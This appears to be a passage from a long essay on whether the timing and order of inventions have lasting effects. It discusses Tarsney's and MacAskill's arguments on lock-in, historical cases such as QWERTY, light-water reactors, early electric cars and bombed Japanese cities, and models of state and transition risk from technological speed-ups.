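The second and fourth rates are thresholds from Tarsney's calculations, which compare two ways of spending a million dollars. The money would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life if spent on public health programmes in poor countries. It could instead raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney deliberately makes this second benefit tiny. If all human labour over those thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, the labour that a million dollars buys would raise it by 2 × 10^-14.

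If civilization stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life annually, this increase is worth 0.00012 healthy years for every year the difference lasts. To match the health programmes, the difference has to last about 83 million years, so r must be below roughly 0.0000012 per cent. Tarsney considers this requirement extremely demanding. The yearly chance alone that another intelligent species will evolve on Earth, and could build a civilization even if humanity has died out, may be higher than that.

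The other calculation supposes that people start to settle other stars in a thousand years, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, and that the average star supports 300 million people. The number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time. Spending on survival now does more good than the health programmes if r is below 0.0135 per cent a year, which means that the difference lasts more than 7,400 years on average. The result is very sensitive to r. Spending on survival does about a three-thousandth as much good as the health programmes if r is 0.1 per cent a year, and 33,000 times as much if r is 0.001 per cent. This is because adding up t³·exp(−rt) over all future time gives 6/r⁴, whereas the sum for a civilization of constant size is 1/r. Where cubic growth dominates, cutting r to a tenth multiplies the value by about 10,000 instead of 10.

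Nobody knows what r is. For the survival of civilization, Tarsney is reasonably confident that it is below 1 per cent a year, but cannot rule out values so low that a difference would probably last until the last stars burn out. This uncertainty makes a difference more likely to last than the average rate would suggest. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million a year. At the lower rate, 99 per cent of differences survive 10,000 years, and at the higher rate almost none do, so the overall chance of survival is nearly 50 per cent. Calculating from the average of the two rates, about half a per cent, would put that chance close to zero.

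So even a small probability that the rate is very low can decide the comparison. Tarsney thinks we should give at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to humanity settling other stars and, if it does, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to r being no more than one in a million. On these assumptions alone, the spending on survival is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. Tarsney concludes that the case for prioritizing the far future survives the objection that our influence fades, provided we are willing to act on minute probabilities of enormous benefits. Many people are not willing to do this, and Tarsney admits to being uneasy about it.

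Two of Tarsney's other conclusions are more relevant to the order of inventions. First, we should probably think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions, because few differences are likely to last longer. Second, r is probably higher for reforms of values and institutions than for survival, since later people can more easily undo a reform or achieve it themselves. Tarsney leaves speed-ups out of the model because they do not put civilization into a lasting state it would not otherwise have reached.

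### Would good civilizations end up in the same place?

If all surviving civilizations eventually discover the same values and act on them, earlier differences in values matter only until then. Bostrom raised a possibility of this kind in his reply to Beckstead. In Tarsney's terms, this convergence would be a cancelling event that is almost certain to come.

Some historical evidence points this way. Over the past few centuries, prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the position of women have changed in the same direction in many countries. The World Values Survey finds that as societies industrialize and then move to knowledge-based work, people tend to become less traditional and care more about self-expression. Even dictatorships now commonly claim to be democratic. Advanced AI might take this process further by correcting the factual mistakes and bad reasoning behind many moral disagreements.

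In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) accepts that these considerations have some force but doubts they are enough. People who grew up with modern values will naturally see a trend towards those values as progress. The trend may also be a single historical development that could have gone differently, for instance if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Or liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they might not survive in an economy that no longer needs human labour. Many past reforms came about because the victims organized and protested, which chickens cannot do and digital minds could not do if their makers designed them never to complain.

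Moorhouse and MacAskill think further reflection could make people's views diverge. If two people start with nearly the same view and each revises it partly at random, the expected distance between their views grows with the square root of time. AI advisers could correct every factual error and still leave people with different starting points. Many people might also reject what a wiser version of themselves would recommend.

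Tarsney uses the same random walk to show that a difference can last without lock-in. If a society's values are equally likely to get better or worse each year, an improvement of one step now raises their expected level by one step at every later date. This is like the middle row of the market table, where A's expected lead stays at three but is much smaller than the random movements. An early difference in values fades on average only if something pulls societies back towards a common point. We can't tell from a few centuries of agreement whether such a pull exists, because those societies were also trading with and copying one another and building similar economies.

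### MacAskill's case for lasting lock-in

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that our actions can have lasting influence, against the objection that their effects will "wash out" unless they prevent extinction. MacAskill accepts that civilization has always been in flux, but compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably before coming to rest in one slot.

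MacAskill uses *persistent path-dependence* for cases where an event could easily have gone otherwise, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's future, and those effects change how good we should expect that future to be. This is broader than lock-in because it includes cases where change remains possible but never happens. If a dictator could change course at any time but never will, the effect on the future is the same as if change were impossible.

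So far, even the most powerful rulers have died and have been unable to dictate what their successors believe. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could remove both limits. A government could write a constitution, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and give that AGI control of the police and army. The government could keep copies of the AGI in many places in case some were damaged. It could also restart the original version from time to time to check whether the goals of later versions had gradually changed. Training the AGI is the most doubtful step, because people would have to give it exactly the goals they intend.

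Rulers might also live forever, either through medicine or as digital copies. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the Politburo and the army with the copies. Even mortal rulers could pass on their values exactly if they could design the next generation, whether biological or digital. People might also alter their own minds so that, for example, a believer could no longer doubt their religion.

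The upheavals that used to overthrow established powers might become rarer, because new technology has been one of their main causes. If the technological completion conjecture is true, a surviving civilization will eventually run out of important things to invent, and the arrangements in place at that point may be harder to dislodge. So early differences could last even when a technology is certain to arrive.

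Competition from outsiders could end too, if one country came to dominate the world or if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that defenders would have the advantage in a war between star systems. An invading fleet would have to cross many light years, probably in plain view, and at the speeds required, even a collision with dust would cause an explosion.

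A short period of secure power may be enough to start the process. Rulers who are safe for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanence depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before and always carries a 10 per cent risk. The rulers then have a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty, or about ten million years, and the chance keeps shrinking towards zero. If the risk also halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, they have an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. In general, a regime has some chance of lasting for ever only if its yearly risks add up to a finite total over all future time. This requires the risks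 to fall faster than 1/t, so it cannot happen with Tarsney's constant rate.

The mechanisms could appear close together, because AGI might compress a great deal of invention into a few years or decades. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a short summary of the essay, MacAskill gives a more than one in three chance that such an explosion in AI ability will start within ten years. The essay itself concludes that events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have effects that last as long as civilization.

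A difference that would normally fade can become permanent if it survives until lock-in. MacAskill suggests that the liberal values of the US Constitution's framers may turn out to be an example. Those values have survived for some 250 years in modified form, and they could last indefinitely if the United States led the development of AGI and built them into the institutions that AGI enforced. If a difference has a 1 per cent chance of being cancelled each year, it has a 78 per cent chance of surviving until a lock-in 25 years away, but only 37 per cent if the lock-in is a century away. So the date of AGI could affect which values become permanent, even if AGI is certain to arrive.

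### Replies to MacAskill

One reader of the summary objected that the ability to redesign minds should make the world less stable, because groups that locked themselves in would lose to groups that could still change. This seems right where rivals can defeat each other. It applies less to a world government with no rivals, or to star systems that nobody can conquer, which are the cases where MacAskill expects differences to last longest.

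Another reader doubted that a single culture could last across many stars, because messages would take years to arrive and each settlement would change in its own way. Copies of the same AGI might limit this drift by enforcing the same constitution everywhere. But they would also have to agree, without consulting one another, on how to handle situations the constitution's authors never imagined.

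MacAskill claimed in a 2022 book that history tends to move from early flexibility to later rigidity. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a blog post published before the 2025 essay, called this claim contentious. The 2025 essay is less open to this criticism because it relies mainly on technologies that do not yet exist, but for the same reason, historical evidence can do little to confirm it.

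Even when an early difference would last, we may not know whether its effects would be good or bad. Immortal rulers, for example, might entrench their mistakes, or they might live long enough to learn from them. MacAskill's argument about the direction of the effect is strongest for a world dictatorship, because people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic, and afterwards nobody can make them listen to criticism. For most of the other mechanisms, it is easier to tell that they would preserve something than whether it would be good.

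### Which differences would survive?

MacAskill doubts that extinction is as special as the objection about washing out assumes. If humanity died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilization while the Earth was still habitable. If none did, there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. These estimates give only about a one-in-four chance that human extinction would leave the region permanently empty, so preventing it would mostly affect who lives there. That difference would still last a very long time. An even chance of a successor within 500 million years amounts to a rate of about 1.4 in a billion per year, far below the one in a million that Tarsney considers a safe upper limit for replacements of all kinds.

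Control of resources is probably the next most durable difference, if star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill thinks. Those who reached stars first, or were rich enough to buy them when governments first sold them, could keep them indefinitely. Later trade would still depend on who owned what at the start. Someone who believes in convergence could accept all this but argue that ownership would not matter, because every owner would eventually want to use the stars in the same way.

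Tarsney and MacAskill disagree most about institutions. Tarsney expects them to fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction, and all past experience supports this. MacAskill expects an AGI-enforced constitution or treaty to be an exception. If nobody ever creates one, Tarsney's expectation seems safer.

MacAskill cares more about values than about the survival of any particular regime, because values determine what people do with whatever they control. Convergence would erase differences in values. The two views can both be partly right if convergence is slow and lock-in is quick, because societies would then make their values permanent before they had finished correcting them. In that case, a technology that arrived a few decades earlier or later could permanently affect values.

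None of MacAskill's mechanisms is specifically about technical standards, such as keyboard layouts. Arthur's model shows how people can be stuck with a standard for as long as they use the kind of machine it applies to, which may be centuries. A standard could outlast many governments and still make little difference to how well things go. Tarsney makes a similar point about a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground. Burying it makes a difference that may well last a million years, but nobody's life will be better for it.

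## Have the timing and order of inventions had lasting effects in the past?

A standard that is still in use after a century may have survived because of an early accident, or because it was as good as any alternative. Only in the first case has the timing of events had a lasting effect. Economic historians have tried to determine which explanation is right for keyboards, nuclear reactors and cars. Other economists have studied whether a temporary advantage or disaster in a town permanently changes where people live.

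### The QWERTY keyboard

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) traced the QWERTY keyboard layout to a mechanical fault. In the 1860s the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes became, by David's count, the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. Each key on his machine swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper, and if the typist struck two keys in quick succession, their bars could clash and jam. The typist couldn't see the printing point, so a jam might produce a string of repeated letters before anyone noticed. Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the clashes. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and gave the layout nearly its present form.

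QWERTY's early lead was tiny. A typewriter cost $125, and the United States had only about 5,000 of them in 1880. Other inventors soon avoided the jams, for instance by putting the type on a revolving sleeve. Two rival makers, Hammond and Blickensderfer, offered an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even though engineers had removed the original reason for it.

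David's explanation depends on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and suited Remington's keyboard from the start. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. These are increasing returns like those in Arthur's model. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adopted the layout that typists knew. If touch typing had come a decade later, another layout might have had more users by then. Nobody can check this, and David offered the story only as an illustration, so it does not show how much of the economy works the same way.

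He also claimed that the industry had settled on "the wrong system", citing a keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. In US Navy experiments during the 1940s, typists who switched to it reportedly became so much faster that the Navy would recover the cost of retraining them within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, rejected this claim and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. A shorter magazine version, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), sets out their case against the Navy study. In that study, fourteen typists spent 83 hours on the Dvorak keyboard and went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75 per cent. Eighteen others retrained on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent. But the Navy measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but averaged the QWERTY typists' first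 four tests and last four, which raised their starting speed and lowered their final one. The change to the starting speed alone cut their measured gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment himself. Liebowitz and Margolis add that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, it would return at least 23 times its cost within a year, and no employer with a large typing pool would have turned that down.

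They trust a 1950s test for the General Services Administration, which handles supplies for the US government, more. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. After that, they improved more slowly than ten equally skilled QWERTY typists who received extra training on that keyboard.

This criticism is enough to discount the Navy study. The government test is less decisive, because all its subjects began as QWERTY typists. It shows that experienced typists shouldn't switch, as David's explanation requires, but it is much weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, points out that three of the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak typists ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis read these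 figures as no clear advantage. Kay replies that an advantage of that size would normally be enough to win in a competitive market, unless something like the cost of retraining prevented it.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that luck gave QWERTY its lead. In the popular story, a single typing contest in Cincinnati in 1888 decided the matter, because the world's only touch typist won it and happened to use a Remington. They searched *The New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many contests, with fast typists on several machines. One champion typed 179 words in a minute on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard. Rival makers therefore had a fair chance to demonstrate their keyboards, and most offices buying a typewriter had no typists yet. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein 2009) quotes a laboratory experiment in which, over sixty rounds of competition between two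 platforms, the subjects never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a large head start. But David thinks typists' years of practice held QWERTY in place, and laboratory subjects have no such practice to lose.

In a rejoinder, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism*, David accused his critics of misstating the facts. Later work has moved away from the idea that the layout itself was an accident. Kay calculates that if Sholes had placed the letters at random, the chance of all the letters of "typewriter" landing in the top row would have been about one in 5,000, which supports the old story that salesmen wanted to type the word quickly. He also finds that the layout was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have found in 1873. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, go further and treat the layout as creative design that also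 served a business strategy. These findings are compatible with path dependence, because laptops still use the layout even though the problem that Sholes may have solved very well was temporary.

QWERTY has lasted about 150 years and slows typing by at most a few per cent. Even that disadvantage may have ended long ago. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, argues that the layout was technically inefficient only between the invention of Dvorak's layout and the arrival of the personal computer, since people who compose at the screen are limited by how fast they think of something to say.

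### Submarines and power stations

The choice of nuclear reactor design had higher stakes. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, called *light water*, to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite cooled by gas. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

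Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, explains why the alternatives to light water reactors did not win the market. The US Navy adopted light water early for its submarines and spent heavily on developing it. Light water therefore had a long head start when electricity companies began to want reactors, and it was entrenched by the time the alternatives were ready for the market. Power stations don't need the compact engines that submarines do, so the order of the two uses plausibly affected which design won. If power stations had come first, engineers would have gained their early experience on reactors designed for power stations.

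Cowan interprets the history using Arthur's theory, and the history fits the theory well. It is harder to say how much the outcome mattered. Cowan reports that light water is "considered inferior to other technologies", but this compares a design that engineers have improved over hundreds of plants with designs that never had that chance. Nobody knows how cheap or safe the alternatives would have become. The same difficulty arises wherever increasing returns are strong, because the losing technologies aren't developed far enough to show how good they could have been. The record does show that an advantage from the 1950s has lasted some seventy years.

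### Electricity grids and early American cars

In 1900 petrol cars made up only about a fifth of American car production, and the rest ran on electricity or steam. A decade later petrol dominated. The usual explanation is that electric cars were expensive and technically inferior. In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, the economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen describe how they tested this with data on more than 36,000 passenger car models from 1895 to 1942. Electric cars did cost more, but not relative to their performance, and in the 1910s they could travel about 90 miles on a charge.

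*The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021) uses statistical models of how manufacturers chose between the technologies. According to Anthropocene Magazine (2021), it matches car models to the roads, petrol supply and electricity supply of the places that produced them. Poor access to electricity confined the makers of electric cars to cities. Grids expanded in the following decades, but the industry had committed to petrol by the 1910s. In the early 1930s most American households still had a poor electricity supply or none, because private companies could not make money from them. Federal loans finally paid for rural lines, but decades too late for electric cars.

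Taalbi and Nielsen then used their models to simulate grids spreading at a similar pace but 15 or 20 years earlier. This was enough to tip the balance towards electric cars, especially in large cities. In a commentary on the study, *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, Bakker (2021) puts the electric share at 68 to 79 per cent with grids 20 years earlier, and the fall in carbon dioxide emissions at 60 per cent per car. Taalbi and Nielsen give a reduction of up to 75 per cent per mile travelled in 1940. They think the most plausible alternative is a divided system, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside.

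Of all the cases here, this one comes closest to a measured effect of timing, in this case the gap between the arrival of the grid and that of the mass-market car. But the estimate rests on a simulation that changes one thing and holds the rest of history fixed. With better grids in 1900, inventors might have put more effort into batteries, which would strengthen the result, or oil companies might have cut their prices and built filling stations sooner, which would weaken it. The models can't settle this, because their data come only from the history in which petrol won. It seems well supported that electricity supply affected what manufacturers built, but the exact market share is much less certain.

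Petrol's dominance has lasted for more than a century, and electric cars are now eroding it. The extra carbon dioxide will last longer, because part of any large release stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years. A by-product of an early choice can therefore outlast the machines, although the direct benefit of choosing differently would have faded once electric cars returned.

### Old portage towns and bombed cities

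Lasting effects are easier to test with towns than with a single case such as a keyboard layout, because economists can compare many towns that had an early advantage or suffered a disaster with others that did not.

Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied portage, the carrying of boats or cargo overland between stretches of navigable water. In the south-eastern United States, rivers drop from the uplands to the coastal plain along a boundary called the fall line. Boats from the sea had to stop there, so traders gathered at the rapids, and some of the falls later drove mills. Richmond in Virginia and Augusta in Georgia grew up at such places. Railways and other sources of power made these advantages obsolete long ago, but the old portage sites have remained important, according to the summary of *Portage*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's working-paper version. If those advantages alone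 had sustained the towns, the sites should by now be no more populous than similar places nearby.

The towns may have survived because of *sunk costs*, meaning houses, streets and factories that people had already paid for and would not abandon. If so, the effect should shrink as the old structures wear out. Or the towns may enjoy increasing returns, as firms and workers move to places that already have many of both, which could make the effect last much longer. The sites' continued importance, and signs that it has even grown, favour increasing returns.

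If the railway had reached the region before the traders did, nobody would have needed to unload boats at the rapids, and some of today's cities would probably stand elsewhere. This effect of order has outlasted its cause by more than a century, but it is modest, since most of the people who now live at a portage site would otherwise be living in some other city.

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, found what looks like the reverse. They followed the populations of Japan's regions from the Stone Age to modern times, and studied how Allied bombing in the Second World War changed the relative sizes of Japanese cities. The bombing comes close to an experiment because it was enormous, temporary, and far heavier in some cities than in others. The typical city regained its earlier relative size in about 15 years, whereas the damaged cities should have stayed smaller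 if city sizes depended mainly on chance and momentum. Davis and Weinstein conclude that lasting features of a location, such as a harbour or a plain, decide which regions are densely populated, while increasing returns affect how large the differences become.

A follow-up paper, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, tested whether a city's industry can have more than one stable pattern. If so, a large enough shock should move a city permanently from one pattern to another. Data on 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries did not support this idea, and cities typically recovered even the particular industries they had lost. Hiroshima's destroyed centre became the city's centre again in only about five years. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare list similar findings for Germany after the Second World War and for Vietnam.

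Other disasters have had lasting effects. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 damaged cities in the American West. Between 1900 and 1970, the worst-hit cities grew about 0.75 percentage points a year more slowly than those that escaped damage, and they showed no sign of catching up. Over seventy years, that difference leaves a city about 40 per cent smaller than it would have been.

These results fit together if the effect of a shock depends on how settled the pattern was when it came. Traders reached the fall line before the region had large inland cities, and the earthquake struck while migrants to the West were still choosing where to live. Japan's cities were old by 1945. Their people knew where they had lived and worked, owners still had their land, and the railways led to the same places, so everyone had good reason to expect everyone else to return. In Arthur's model, too, a few customers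 decide the market only if they come early. If so, the recovery of Japanese cities is weaker evidence against path dependence than it first appears, because a locked-in pattern would also survive a temporary shock. Davis and Weinstein's own explanation, that geography pulls people back, accounts for the recovery just as well. The portage towns are a better test between the two explanations, because they remained after their geographical advantage disappeared.

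### Nuclear fission and the calendar

Some inventions matter because of what else is happening when they arrive. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. The first atomic bombs fell on Japan in August 1945, less than seven years after the discovery.

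Fission could easily have been discovered earlier or later. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and believed it had made new, heavier elements. That year the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed this up. If someone had, and a bomb had taken equally long to build, the first one would have been ready in 1941, in the middle of the war. If Hahn and Strassmann's result had come four years later than it did, the same development time would have meant a first bomb in 1949, when the war was over and the United States and the Soviet Union were already hostile.

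But the interval would not have stayed the same. The United States built the bomb quickly because it was at war and feared a German one. In peacetime, in the mid-1930s, governments might have ignored the discovery for years, or several might have started secret programmes and more than one side might have entered the war with nuclear weapons. The effects of a later discovery are just as hard to assess. Countries might have developed the bomb more slowly and with less fear, without destroying any city. Or the world might have entered the Cold War without the example of Hiroshima, and learned what such weapons do only when both sides had hundreds of them.

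Historians can examine what each government knew, wanted and could afford, and that work will make some of these alternatives look more plausible than others. But they can't compare our world with a group of worlds in which fission was discovered in 1934, the way researchers could compare 114 Japanese cities or thousands of car models. The case makes it very believable that a few years can matter, though it doesn't show how much, or whether an earlier or a later discovery would have been safer. Every one of these histories contains nuclear weapons, so the date of discovery permanently changes where civilization ends up only if it changes whether humanity survives them or settles some lasting rule about their use.

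### From a century to a million years

The table shows how long each effect has lasted and how large it seems to be. Fission is missing because nobody has an estimate.

| Case | When the pattern formed | Duration so far | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY keyboard | 1870s to 1890s | about 150 years | between nothing and a few per cent of typing speed |
| Light-water reactors | 1950s and 1960s | about 70 years | unknown |
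| Petrol cars | 1900s and 1910s | over a century, now weakening | perhaps most of the US car market, and 60 per cent of emissions per car |
| Portage towns | before the railways | over a century after portage stopped mattering | which sites became cities |
| Bombed Japanese cities | 1940s | about 15 years | little or nothing after recovery |

None of these durations comes near the thousands or millions of years that Tarsney's comparisons require. Modern technology is too young to have produced a longer record, so that alone proves little. But a record this short is hardly enough to distinguish effects that will last from effects that won't.

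Suppose an early difference has survived for 150 years, and the yearly chance of something cancelling it is either one in a thousand or one in a million. The chance of its lasting 150 years is 86 per cent at the higher rate and 99.985 per cent at the lower. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the lower one only from 50 to 54 per cent. Yet the difference has a fair chance of surviving a million years at the lower rate and practically none at the higher.

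More cases would help, but researchers would need a great many. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million per year, they would need about three million years of combined observation without a cancellation, such as 20,000 separate cases lasting 150 years each. They would also have to choose the cases fairly, because a sample of famous survivors makes persistence look more common than it is. Economists write about QWERTY because it survived, for example, but few people study the standards that users abandoned within a decade.

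These particular effects will probably end anyway, because a standard matters only while people use the machines it applies to, and electric cars have already begun to displace petrol ones. Projecting the history of petrol cars a million years ahead would assume that nobody replaces them.

This history is also limited as evidence against lasting lock-in. The bombed cities recovered because millions of people were free to go back and rebuild, and people abandon old standards when somebody invents a replacement they are free to adopt. An AGI-enforced constitution of the kind MacAskill describes would remove those freedoms.

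## Can speeding up everything at once change the outcome?

In each of the historical cases, one development came early or late while the timing of everything else stayed the same. If all technology speeds up together, every invention comes sooner and the order stays the same. In the two-technology model, introducing both technologies five years earlier left the chance of survival at 90.5 per cent. But that model had no risk until the dangerous technology arrived, so the five years skipped were safe. In the real world, nuclear weapons already exist, so humanity will spend less time exposed to them if it gets past its present condition sooner.

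### State risk and transition risk

Beckstead's rough calculation about nuclear war depends on this exposure. If humanity gets through a century's worth of development in 99 years, a war has one year less in which to break out. In a future expected to last ten billion years, the lower risk adds 100 expected years, about a hundred times the gain that Beckstead's comparison assigns to arriving a year early.

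The same reasoning applies to natural hazards. Beckstead cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres across has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting Earth in a given century, or 10^-8 a year. If such an impact would certainly cause extinction, having a reliable defence one year earlier would also add 100 expected years.

State risk grows with time, while transition risk comes with each new step. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. A model already in use can do harm in any month, so the risk grows the longer it is used. Training a stronger model adds a risk that depends on how far its abilities advance, not how fast. If developers slow down, they therefore add months of state risk without reducing the transition risk. If they pause, they take no new steps for a while, but the existing models can still do harm.

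Beckstead's gain would disappear if the danger of nuclear war were a transition risk. If it came entirely from a few destabilizing inventions, each of which set off one crisis when it arrived, humanity would go through the same crises in 99 years instead of 100. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a forum post by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, reminded one reader of the question whether to walk or run in the rain. A runner spends less time under the falling drops, but would hit just as many as a walker if the drops hung motionless in the air.

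### Less time at each level of technology

Aschenbrenner later developed the argument with another economist, Philip Trammell. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with state risk alone. Let A be the overall level of technology, and let δ(A) be the hazard rate at that level. It reflects everything people can do by then, including both engineering viruses and making vaccines. Cumulative risk X is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the chance of surviving is

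S = exp(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A) dt

If technology keeps advancing, it passes through each level once, so we can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year. Write Ȧ for the speed at which technology advances. Civilization spends a time dA/Ȧ on a small step dA, and therefore

X = ∫ (δ(A)/Ȧ) dA

A higher speed means dividing by a larger number. Civilization still goes through every level, but it spends less time at each.

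Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year for the next hundred years of development and negligible afterwards. At normal speed, X is 0.1 and the risk of catastrophe is 9.5 per cent. At double speed, the same inventions arrive in the same order, but the dangerous period lasts only fifty years, so X is 0.05 and the risk is 4.9 per cent.

People living through the speed-up might think it was making the world more dangerous. If the annual hazard were 0.05 per cent in the first half of the 100-year stretch and 0.15 per cent in the second, it would triple after 25 years instead of 50. The total risk would still fall from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent, because each half would last half as long.

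This argument depends on X being finite. If the hazard stayed at 0.1 per cent for ever, X would be infinite and catastrophe would be certain sooner or later. A temporary speed-up would subtract only a finite amount from X, leaving it infinite. A permanent speed-up could make survival possible, but only if the pace kept increasing. Suppose, for example, that the hazard is inversely proportional to A. If A grows by the same amount every year, the hazard eventually falls like 1/t, which adds up to infinity even if the pace doubles. If A grows like the square of time, the hazard falls like 1/t², which has a finite sum.

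In this model, a permanent halt to progress eventually leads to catastrophe, because the hazard stays constant at a level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to go through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and repeating them enough times would presumably end in catastrophe.

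"Fatal" here means that civilization is certain to end eventually, whether soon or late. At a constant hazard of 0.01 per cent a year, civilization lasts 10,000 years on average, and at 0.1 per cent it lasts 1,000. If the hazard will never decline, rushing from the lower level to the higher one leaves the chance of lasting for ever at zero but shortens civilization's expected life by about 9,000 years. *Existential Risk and Growth* allows for such cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an example in which advanced AI runs the economy and nobody reduces the danger. The hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so faster growth shortens civilization's expected life.

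The lead also has to last. If technology jumps ahead for ten years and then falls back onto its old path, civilization spends those ten years at a different hazard but skips no part of the path. If that hazard is 0.15 per cent a year instead of 0.1, the temporary lead adds about half a percentage point to the total risk.

### Why Ord's verdict is different

Ord argues that a uniform shift does harm when the end of civilization also comes earlier, because civilization loses a year at its present level and gets nothing in return. Trammell and Aschenbrenner seem to say the opposite about the same event. Ord explains in a footnote that the difference depends on which curve the speed-up moves.

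Let S(t) be the survival curve, the chance that civilization still exists t years from now. A shift of d years could change it in two ways:

Survival curve moves: the chance of lasting t years becomes S(t + d)

Hazard curve moves: the chance of lasting t years becomes S(t + d)/S(d)

When the survival curve moves, civilization reaches each later stage sooner but with the same probability as before, because it faces all the danger of the skipped years during the jump. Ord identifies this with transition risk. When the hazard curve moves, civilization avoids the danger of the skipped years, and dividing by S(d) removes that danger from the calculation. This is state risk. If the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and the shift is one year, S(d) is 0.999, so civilization becomes about 0.1 per cent more likely to reach each later stage.

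For a small shift, the two assumptions lead to different values. Let V be the expected value of the future, v_0 the value of a year at the present level, and δ the present hazard rate:

Survival curve moves: gain ≈ −v_0d

Hazard curve moves: gain ≈ (δV − v_0)d

Both include the term −v_0d, which is Ord's loss. State risk adds δVd, the value of being more likely to have a future at all. In the million-year example, V is about ten million units and v_0 is 1, so with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, a one-year shift gains roughly 10,000 units and loses 1. It breaks even at a hazard of only one in ten million a year. But if the hazard and the value per year never changed, V would be v_0/δ and the shift would be worth nothing, because every later year would be as dangerous as the one skipped.

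The two results are compatible, and the question is how much of today's danger humanity can escape by developing further. A reader of Aschenbrenner's post thought the hazard would fall close to zero if growth stopped, since nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. Trammell replied that if the hazard is now 1 per cent a century, most of it probably comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, so stopping growth might reduce it only to 0.8 per cent. Estimates for this century as a whole are much higher than 1 per cent, but they mostly reflect technologies that people expect later.

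Trammell's figures are guesses, but the argument does not depend on their accuracy, because a state risk of 0.8 per cent a century is 800 times the break-even rate in the million-year example. The argument does depend on a large V, and V is large only if the hazard eventually falls.

### Would a richer world be safer?

Nothing in the model so far gives a reason to expect that. Technology has probably made the world more dangerous over the past century, and X is finite only if this trend reverses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that it might, because richer societies buy more safety.

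They let A stand for the most that society could consume and x for the share it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for the sake of safety, for instance by monitoring for pandemics or banning a profitable but risky process. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. With α above zero, better technology is more dangerous if x stays the same. With β greater than α, a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety would become steadily safer.

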